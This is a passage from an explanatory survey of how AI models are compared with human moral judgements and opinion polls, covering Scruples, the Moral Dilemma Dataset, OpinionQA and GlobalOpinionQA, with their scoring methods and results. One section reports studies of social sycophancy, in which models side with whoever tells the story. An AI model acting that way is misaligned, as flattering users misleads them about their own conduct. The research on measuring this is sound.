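The researchers vetted these raters with a statistical method that scores each person's reliability by how much they agree with the others. This screens out careless workers, but it may also exclude people with unusual standards, in which case Dilemmas understates how much people disagree.

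Scruples also gave 20 of the pairs to 1,000 additional raters and looked for a few underlying traits that might explain their choices, as some psychologists explain moral judgements by how much people care about harm or fairness. A linear model explained little of the variation. Random pairing may be part of the reason, since the two actions are often unrelated and neither is clearly worse.

### The best achievable score

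The votes are only a sample, so even a perfect prediction of the community's true split will rarely match them. If the community splits evenly between two verdicts, the share in a sample of eight votes differs from the true share by 14 percentage points on average. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best achievable score, which is the score for predicting the true share of people behind each verdict without knowing which raters voted. The estimate takes four steps.

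1. **Votes as a sample.** Let p be the true shares for one anecdote, N the number of votes and Y the count for each verdict. If raters vote independently, the counts follow a multinomial distribution: Y ~ Multinomial(p, N).

2. **A prior for the shares.** Nobody observes p, so the method needs a description of which splits are common. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1: p ~ Dirichlet(α). There is one positive number in α for each verdict. Their proportions set the average split, and their total sets how much anecdotes differ from it. With a low total most anecdotes are close to unanimous, and with a high total they all divide in much the same way. The researchers chose the α that made the votes in the whole dataset most probable.

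3. **Updating on the votes.** Bayes' rule combines the prior with the votes on one anecdote. For these two distributions, that only requires addition: p | Y ~ Dirichlet(α + Y).

4. **Averaging the score.** The method draws possible values of p from this updated distribution (the posterior) thousands of times, scores each draw against the actual votes, and averages the results. For cross-entropy, the score of one anecdote is

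S = −E[ Σ (Yⱼ / N) log pⱼ ]

where j runs over the verdicts and E is the average over the posterior.

Suppose there are only two verdicts, α is (1, 1), which makes every split equally likely beforehand, and nine of ten raters blame the author. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 2), with an average share of 83% for blame. The best cross-entropy a model can average on items like this one is then 0.37, in natural logarithms, which Scruples uses throughout. A prediction of 90% to 10% would score 0.33, but only someone who had seen the votes could know to make it. A 50/50 guess would score 0.69.

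In simulations, the estimate was within about 1% of the true value for accuracy and cross-entropy. For F1, the error reached 3.1% when each item had only three raters. The method also applies to other datasets with several labels per item, and to most scoring measures.

The estimate assumes that raters vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Both assumptions are doubtful on a forum, because raters can read earlier comments and an outrageous story may attract more votes. If early comments sway later ones, the final count depends partly on who commented first, which no model could predict from the story. The best achievable score would then be worse than the estimate.

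### Separating a split community from an unsure model

To separate disagreement among people from a model's own uncertainty, Lourie and colleagues changed the model's last layer.

A classifier normally ends in a softmax layer, which converts a raw score z for each verdict into a probability:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Softmax normalization discards the overall size of the scores, but the Dirichlet-multinomial layer keeps it. The layer uses αⱼ = exp(zⱼ) as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible splits. The mean of this distribution is αⱼ / Σαₖ, which equals the softmax probability. The larger the sum of the α values, the more sure the model is of the split.

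Two predictions with the same average can then mean very different things:

| Model's output | Average prediction | Meaning | Chance that ten raters all blame the author | Chance of a 5–5 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = (50, 50) | 50/50 | people are split | 0.1% | 23% |
| α = (0.5, 0.5) | 50/50 | people probably lean strongly one way, but the model can't tell which | 18% | 6% |

Training uses these differences. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual vote counts. With A for the total of the α values, and leaving out a term that the model cannot affect, it is

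−log [ Γ(A) / Γ(N + A) × Π Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ) ]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. After a 10–0 vote, the first output in the table gets a much larger penalty than the second. After a 5–5 vote, it gets a smaller one. The method needs the vote counts, so it cannot work with a dataset that publishes only majority labels.

### Results in 2020

Lourie and colleagues trained BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), language models that are tiny by current standards. The table gives cross-entropy on the test sets, where lower is better.

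| Predictor | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa trained on majority labels | 1.046 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Best achievable score (estimate) | 0.742 | 0.498 |

A uniform guess is a weak baseline for Anecdotes because more than half of all votes go to one verdict. Always predicting the forum's overall vote shares, without reading the stories, would score about 1.13. The best model closed only about a quarter of the gap between that score and the best achievable one. On Dilemmas, where a uniform guess is a fair baseline, the best model closed about two thirds of the gap. This supports the researchers' view that the models struggled more with following a complicated story than with simple ethical comparisons.

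Training on all the votes helped slightly. On the development set, replacing majority labels with soft labels improved RoBERTa's score from 1.043 to 1.027 on Anecdotes and from 0.578 to 0.570 on Dilemmas. The Dirichlet-multinomial layer matched both soft-label scores, so the improvement seems to come from using all the votes rather than from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The layer does make a 50% prediction easier to interpret. Treating every vote as a separate training example did not help RoBERTa on Anecdotes (1.045), perhaps because the few posts with thousands of votes had too much influence.

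### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Models can now give sensible verdicts without training on the forum's votes, so later work has tested whether their answers split the way people's do. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. After filtering, their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

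The researchers kept only NTA and YTA votes, which they relabelled "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each story without the forum's language. They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as it had human votes, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. With two possible answers, the gap between those shares equals the total variation distance.

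The average gap was about 0.25 for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not improve on the best single models.

Measured by average gap, the best single models did little or no better than two crude strategies, and the panel did only slightly better. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five bands of consensus level between 0.5 and 1, so the average consensus level is about 0.75. Predicting a 50/50 split for every dilemma would therefore give an average gap of about 0.25, and so would always identifying the majority verdict and giving it 100%.

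The breakdown by consensus level explains why. The models' verdicts were close to people's where nearly everyone agreed and further away as agreement fell, a pattern that also appears in other datasets. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel, while a 50/50 guess would have been off by only about 0.05. The models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time, so their answers did not reflect how divided people were on contested cases.

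### The values behind the verdicts

Raters on the forum usually explain their votes, and Russo and colleagues asked the models for explanations too. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Five people checked the groups.

Nine of the ten values mentioned most often were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference may be stylistic, since dozens of people wrote the human explanations of a given dilemma, while each model answered the same prompt dozens of times.

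To widen the range, the researchers developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works as follows:

- Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across the whole dataset.
- For each topic, fit a Dirichlet distribution that starts from those overall frequencies but can depart from them.
- For each answer the model has to give, draw a profile from the topic's distribution, such as three values with different weights.
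- Put the profile in the prompt and tell the model to judge the dilemma by it.

Although the profiles contain no information about how people voted on the dilemma, they reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%.

The detail of the 60 values seems to matter, because profiles drawn in the same way from six broad moral categories, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement in the study. This result counts against the idea that any random variation in the prompt would have spread out the answers and produced the same improvement. In the published version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) also tried the method on 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The gain was smaller than on the original data but still large.

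A user normally sees only one answer, so users benefit little from a varied set of answers. The published version therefore tested a single explanation that combined several profiles. A hundred participants rated this explanation more pluralistic than the ordinary one, but preferred it in only 51.6% of comparisons.

### Newer models on the same forum

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's verdict depends heavily on how the story is told and how the question is asked. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from early 2025 and allowed all five verdicts.

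Each model usually gave the same verdict when it judged the same post again. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent, did so on 86.6%. The models ran at a fairly low randomness setting, which encourages repetition, but the result fits the one-sided answers in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. Different models agreed on only 70.8% of posts on average. This may be why Russo's panel outperformed its individual models, since most of its variety came from differences between models.

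Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without any edits. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. Verdicts of "no one at fault" were the least stable, changing about half the time across all the edits tested, compared with 8.9% for "other at fault".

The format of the question had an even larger effect. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. When the researchers gave the models only the story, without asking for a judgement, and classified the resulting advice, 55% of the verdicts differed. The share that blamed the post's author fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A benchmark that asks for a one-word verdict may therefore reveal little about the advice a user would get.

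*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested more recent models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It used 1,000 pairs of stories from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark that measures how far models go to protect a user's self-image. One story in each pair is by a poster whom the forum cleared, and the other retells the conflict from the opposing side. A model that answers NTA to both has cleared whichever party told the story.

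DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of pairs through its developer interface but in 43.0% through its public chat app. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. Results for a model may therefore not hold for the product most people use. Neither study compared the models with the full distribution of votes, so neither shows whether the gap Russo and colleagues found has narrowed.

### What the forum's votes measure

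Every story comes from one party to the conflict, and raters never hear from the other. Over half of the votes in Scruples favour the story's author. This could mean that most authors behaved well, that they told their stories to their own advantage, or that people with a good case are more eager to post, but the votes don't show which. Raters judged only the story as told, so a fuller account of the same events might have produced a different split.

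The raters are also self-selected and choose which stories to judge. Few state their age or gender. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) point out that Reddit users' cultural backgrounds are unknown and that Americans dominate most of the site's forums. They cite a 2025 analysis by Yudkin and colleagues, which concluded that this forum's judgements largely fit American values. Kostiuk and colleagues instead use 3,023 dilemmas from a long-running Danish radio programme, where three guests discuss each one.

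Another problem is that raters can see each other's verdicts. Lourie and colleagues note that the comment box appears above the existing comments, so raters can vote without reading them, but nothing stops them from scrolling down first. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that indicates how much this could matter. The researchers asked 2,159 people to judge stories from the forum, showed some of them how its users had voted, and asked them all again. Of those who saw the split, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw no votes. The figure was 27.3% for people who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

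If the same thing happens on the forum, its votes overstate agreement. The experiment cannot show by how much, because participants saw a summary of the final vote rather than a live thread. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of Reddit's upvotes partly because upvotes concentrate on the leading verdict. Some researchers use a single comment as the forum's verdict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, took a top comment of YTA as the consensus when it chose four posts on which GPT-4o had judged the poster not to be at fault.

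Chen and colleagues' own dataset, MoralMoments, has 54,827 judgements of 135 dilemmas, or about 400 per story, far more than the others. With that many votes, the average sampling error on an evenly split story is about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for 32 votes and 14 for 8. Chen and colleagues started from 102,998 posts, of which only 9,998 had at least 50 usable verdicts.

The datasets also treat the less common verdicts differently. Scruples keeps all five verdicts. MoralMoments merges "everybody is wrong" with "the author is wrong", and "nobody is wrong" with "the other person is wrong", so each vote still records whether the rater blamed the author. The Moral Dilemma Dataset keeps only NTA and YTA. Russo and colleagues say that these two make up 98.6% of the votes, but they also report 63% for one and 27% for the other, which total only 90%. The 2025 version of the paper gives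 the 63% to NTA, which fits the forum's usual skew, but the 2026 version gives it to YTA. In Scruples, the other three verdicts made up nearly 16% of votes. Removing "nobody is wrong" is especially harmful for studying disagreement, because raters can choose it when they see merit on both sides.

Filtering can also change the balance of verdicts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) uses 847 posts from the forum, and the community blamed the poster in 53.6% of them. A model that always sided with the poster would be wrong on most of these posts, though it would do well on a typical sample.

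### Forum text in training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of Reddit text, which probably includes many of the stories in these datasets together with their verdicts. A model could then score well by reproducing verdicts from its training data. The risk is greatest for Scruples, whose posts have been public since 2018 and 2019.

Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to use recent posts. Russo and colleagues chose posts from after the training cut-off of the GPT models they tested, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 for the same reason. This protection is temporary, because developers can train later models on those posts.

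The other remedy is to disguise the stories. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, then asked the same model three times whether the result looked like a post from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This removes the forum's style, but a model could still recognise the events. It also leaves only a small selection of stories, those least like a typical post.

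Rewriting also means that people and models judge different texts. Raters on the forum read a first-person account that ended with a direct question. The models read a detached summary, and the published examples are in the third person. Russo and colleagues found that readers of the two versions gave matching answers to questions about the plot 86% to 92% of the time, so the rewriting preserved the main facts. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that third-person retelling alone changed 27.3% of models' verdicts. Some of the gap between people and models in the Moral Dilemma Dataset may therefore come from the rewriting. Showing the rewritten dilemmas to new raters would measure how much, and would provide votes that no model could have seen in training.

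## OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, two model tests built from opinion polls

The raters in the Moral Machine and on Reddit chose to take part, so their answers may not represent any wider population. Polling organisations recruit people to represent a whole country, and two datasets from 2023 use their results to test language models. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, covers the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which compares countries, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Using polls removes much of the sampling problem, but pollsters wrote the questions for people, and a model's answers can depend on details such as which option comes first.

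### From poll answers to distributions

OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The raters belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people. Pew invites residents of randomly chosen household addresses to join and pays them for taking part. It reaches people without internet access by phone or by giving them tablets. Each poll has 67 to 139 questions and roughly 2,500 to 10,200 raters.

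Some kinds of people still reply less often than others, so Pew gives each rater a weight. Santurkar and colleagues add up the weights behind each answer:

D(q) = Σ wₕ F(h, q)

F(h, q) is rater h's answer to question q, recorded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The weights w add up to 1. Suppose two raters say yes and a third says no, and the third has a weight of 0.5 because Pew reached too few people like them. The raw share for "yes" is 67%, but the weighted share is 50%.

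The same sum over only Democrats, or only widowed people, gives that group's distribution. OpinionQA does this for 60 groups, each defined by one of 12 traits, such as age, income, religion or party. The model receives one question at a time, so the researchers rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on a rater's previous answer.

GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions: 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which samples at least 1,200 adults in each country. For each question, Durmus and colleagues divide the number of respondents in a country who chose an answer by the number who answered the question. Their formula has no weights, unlike the one in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion.

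OpinionQA starts from individual answers, so researchers can compare groups within it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) does this to find the 500 training questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. GlobalOpinionQA publishes only the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, so researchers would have to go back to the original surveys to compare, for example, young and old Russians.

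### How many of the questions are normative

Both datasets mix normative questions with other kinds, and neither paper counts the normative ones. Santurkar and colleagues print one sample question from each of OpinionQA's 15 polls, which gives a rough idea of the mix. Only two of these ask what is acceptable or what the country should do, one about white people darkening their skin for a Halloween costume and the other about limiting the number of Chinese students. One or two more ask for a looser value judgement, such as whether a decline in organised religion is good for society. The rest ask about habits (how many of the guns at home are kept loaded), beliefs (whether men or women in top business jobs are better at compromise) and forecasts (how the news media will affect the country's problems).

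A longer list of about 40 example questions illustrates the dataset's topics. About ten of them are strictly normative, such as whether private citizens should be allowed to fly drones near crime scenes and whether test scores should count in college admissions. Strictly normative questions may therefore make up a quarter or less of the dataset, though the researchers did not pick the examples at random.

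Choosing questions by topic would not isolate the normative ones. OpinionQA has one question on whether abortion should ever be allowed and another on whether it will be legal in 2050. The second calls for a prediction, and someone who favours legal abortion can still expect a ban.

GlobalOpinionQA also mixes normative questions with other kinds. One question is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, which is normative, while another is whether men make better business executives than women, which is a belief about ability. Durmus and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions by topic, and most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". An average score on either dataset therefore measures opinion in general, so anyone interested in moral or political norms has to select the relevant questions first.

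### Scoring a model against a poll

OpinionQA's alignment score is the average, over a set of questions Q, of one minus a scaled Wasserstein distance:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [ 1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of possible answers apart from "refused". One question asks how important it is for gun owners without children to warn visitors with children that there are guns in the house. The percentages below are invented.

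| Answer | Raters | Model | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Important but not essential | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Not important | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Should not be done | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| **Alignment with raters** | | **0.78** | **0.75** |

With ordered answers, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The raters' totals after the first three answers are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and the model's are 0.90, 1 and 1. The gaps are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.65. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.78. The uniform guess scores almost as well without using the question. SimBench's score corrects for this, but neither dataset's does, so a model can score about 0.8 on them while doing little better than a uniform guess.

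Santurkar and colleagues counted refusals separately. Pew's raters refused 1.5% of the time. Three large OpenAI models trained on human feedback gave refusal a probability of 2% to 4%, and the other six models gave it 13% to 21%. Developers encourage feedback-trained models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but the models rarely did so in the multiple-choice format. The format also hides other kinds of reply, because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 1, even though for some models those letters had only about 30% of the total probability on average.

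GlobalOpinionQA measures the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity is about 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians. This measure ignores the order of the answers, and "don't know" counts as an ordinary answer in some questions. GlobalOpinionQA scores are therefore not comparable with OpinionQA scores.

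### Representativeness, steering and consistency

Santurkar and colleagues use the alignment score in three ways.

Representativeness is the alignment between the answers a model gives without added context and those of the whole public or one group. No model can score 1 for every group, because the groups disagree.

The researchers measured steering by how closely a model aligned with a group after the prompt named that group. They tried three prompts. One gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, one put it in a short self-description, and one told the model to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever prompt brought the model closest to the group. A user would not know in advance which prompt that was, so the steering scores are optimistic.

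Consistency is the share of topics on which the group closest to the model is also the closest group overall. A model that is closest to liberals on every topic scores 1 for ideology, and one that is closest to liberals on guns but to conservatives on religion scores less.

### What the 2023 tests found

The OpinionQA tests covered nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long superseded. Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. The gap between most models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

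OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched public opinion less closely than its older base models, which had only learned to predict text. The table shows alignment with three ideological groups.

| Group | ada (base, 350 million parameters) | davinci (base, 175 billion) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
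| Liberal | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Text-davinci-003's answers were further than davinci's from those of every ideological group, but the difference was smallest for liberals. Text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to one answer. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any group of Democrats would give him. When the researchers reduced each group's answers to the most common one, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well. A test that used only majority labels would therefore have rated it highly representative of Democrats.

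Feedback training may not be the whole cause. Text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model than davinci, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training. AI21's feedback-trained model was at most 0.03 further from any ideological group than the model it came from was. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training in their own model and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on which countries' opinions it resembled.

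Base models were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. All the models poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. But these differences were small. For ada, the gap between the lowest and highest income groups was less than 0.03.

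Santurkar and colleagues ran the steering test on 22 groups, using 500 questions that groups often disagree about. Naming the group moved most models somewhat closer to its opinions, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. After steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.77 for liberals and 0.75 for conservatives. Consistency ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even the models that leaned liberal overall were closest to conservatives on religion.

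Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model. Without added context, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect. The model's answers to the Russian questions stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. The model translated the questions itself, but native speakers rated samples of its translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, so bad translation is an unlikely explanation.

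Steering a model toward a country's views can overshoot, as happened with a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Americans and a similar share of Russians called it unacceptable. When the prompt named no country, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen "acceptable". Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. The prompt had moved the model from a noncommittal answer to a stereotype, and neither resembled Russians' actual responses.

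### Answer order and flat answers

The main objection to these tests is that the models' answers reflect the question format more than any opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argued this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey about matters such as health insurance and employment, and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done.

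They then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. This puts each of the k answers under the letter A equally often, so a model that responds only to their content should choose A with an average probability of 1/k. All the models deviated substantially from this, and smaller ones often strongly favoured A. After averaging over the possible orders, the researchers found that the base models' answers were close to uniform whatever the question. Feedback-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to people's. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census data, but they were closer to it than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

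This can make a model appear to have political or social sympathies. A model that answers every yes-or-no question 50/50 has an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.60 with a group that splits 90 to 10. It seems to represent the first group better, although its answers don't depend on the questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the polls behind both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. Moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers within their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups to be well represented. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers, and had been found to be badly represented. Before the correction for answer order, the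 three clearest exceptions were Llama 2 70B Chat and two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, which had used the most training compute of the models studied.

Both teams had checked whether answer order affected their results. Durmus and colleagues shuffled the answers and reported that their main conclusions remained largely the same, but gave no figures. Santurkar and colleagues gave the models one random order per question. Some scores changed noticeably, such as text-davinci-002's alignment with US citizens, which fell from 0.76 to 0.71. But text-davinci-003 was still closer to liberals than to very conservative people, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.06 to 0.07. A preference for certain letters or positions therefore doesn't seem to explain its liberal lean.

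Shuffling does not resolve the objection about flat answers, because a model that answers uniformly does so in any order. The smallest of the nine models, ada, had the highest alignment with the public, at about 0.83 on the 500 contentious questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) later measured how far a uniform guess was from people's answers on about 500 OpinionQA questions. The distance averaged 0.178, which corresponds to an alignment of about 0.82 if it was scaled in the same way. Ada, the best model of 2023, was therefore probably little better than a uniform guess, and the feedback-trained OpenAI models were worse. The ranking of models by representativeness seems to depend largely on how evenly they spread their probability. The finding that text-davinci-003 leaned liberal is more robust.

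A later model shows a similar lean. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, scored by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters on 1,506 questions from the same polls, had an alignment of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, compared with 0.718 and 0.679 for text-davinci-003. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was no closer to either party, and the gap between the parties was slightly larger.

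Letter probabilities may understate what a model can report about public opinion. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better when it stated percentages. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) avoids letter probabilities by having models either describe a group's distribution of responses or give the score that a randomly selected member would choose.

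### Forced choices and open-ended answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick A, B, C or D on a political question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this format affects chatbots' answers. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They did not test OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA, but these mostly use the same kind of question.

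When the prompt listed the options without requiring a choice, all ten models often failed to pick one, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. Of 100 replies that picked no option, the researchers found that 95 said the model could not express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Prompts that required a choice worked on some models but hardly at all on GPT-4.

Small changes in wording also affected the models' answers. The researchers asked for the model's "view", "opinion" or "perspective" in ten slightly different ways. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. Each model's two most distant results were further apart on the test's political map than Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

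The researchers then asked the same two models to write freely, for instance in a blog post, while still taking a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement, so a habit of agreeing may explain part of the multiple-choice result. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people will use them and limiting claims about a model's values to that setting.

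OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both force a choice, though less visibly. OpinionQA uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, regardless of what the model would have written. GlobalOpinionQA's prompt starts the model's reply with words to the effect of "if I had to select an option, my answer would be", and the model supplies the letter. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that multiple-choice results might not carry over to open-ended conversation. The two datasets are therefore better for comparing how models complete a survey than for predicting what they will tell a user about abortion or immigration.

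### Country opinions in newer models

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five more recent models on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions in *Randomness, Not Representation*. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The researchers made two separate changes that don't affect the meaning. They reversed the order of the answers, and they changed whether the model replied with a number or the words of the answer.

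All five models changed some of their answers. The average shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the sample, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the answers could therefore move a model further than one country's opinions typically differ from the average.

They also told the models to answer as people from each country. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's answers were on average closer to a country's own than the answers of a model told to imitate it.

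Part of that gap may come from the method. GlobalOpinionQA gives only the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, so the human figure for each question is presumably an average, which usually falls near the middle of the scale. The models ran at a setting that makes them give their most likely answer nearly every time, and a single answer can easily fall at one end of the scale. Even a model that always gave a country's majority answer would look erratic by comparison.

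These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that the answers of Anthropic's 2023 model moved towards those of the country named in the prompt. Durmus and colleagues looked at which country's answers the model's most resembled, while Khan and colleagues measured how much the model's answers still differed from those of the country named. A model's answers can be closer to Russians' than to any other country's and still misrepresent Russians, as in the question about unmarried adults.

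On other tests, models can err in the opposite direction. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) scored models on six cultural dimensions and found that their answers for different countries were very similar and mostly near the middle of the scale, unlike the human data. The direction of the error seems to depend on the models and the questions.

Khan and colleagues also showed that adding a neutral option can greatly change a model's answers, as it did for the Moral Machine dilemmas. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered four answers and no midpoint, GPT-4o's choices again favored some countries over others. When they added a fifth answer, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

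### Training models on poll results

Suh and colleagues tested whether training a model on some polls helps it predict others, which it would not if format were the only thing that affected the model's answers. They used SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 poll questions with the answers of various American groups. They trained four models on 3,229 questions from American Trends Panel polls that OpinionQA does not use, then tested them on OpinionQA. Each training prompt named a group, and the models learned to match the full distribution of the group's answers rather than its most common answer.

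The table shows the Wasserstein distance from people's answers, averaged over 22 groups, so lower is better.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Best prompt without examples | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

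The last row shows the distance when the prediction is a fresh sample of the same raters, which is about the lowest a model could reach. With the best prompt, Llama 2 7B was hardly better than a uniform guess. After training, it closed about half the gap between the uniform guess's distance and the one in the last row, and Llama 3 70B closed 57%. The paper reports a reduction in distance of 32% to 46%, but the figures in the table give 32% to 40%.

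Predictions also improved on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and for groups that were not in the training data. Llama 2 7B was not trained on answers broken down by age, but its predictions for age groups improved about as much as those for groups it was trained on.

The trained model also responded to the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for one level of education with the answers of people at other levels. The error grew as the levels became further apart, as do the differences between the people's own answers. The untrained model did not show this pattern. Training can therefore make group prompts work on a model that may otherwise respond to them poorly.

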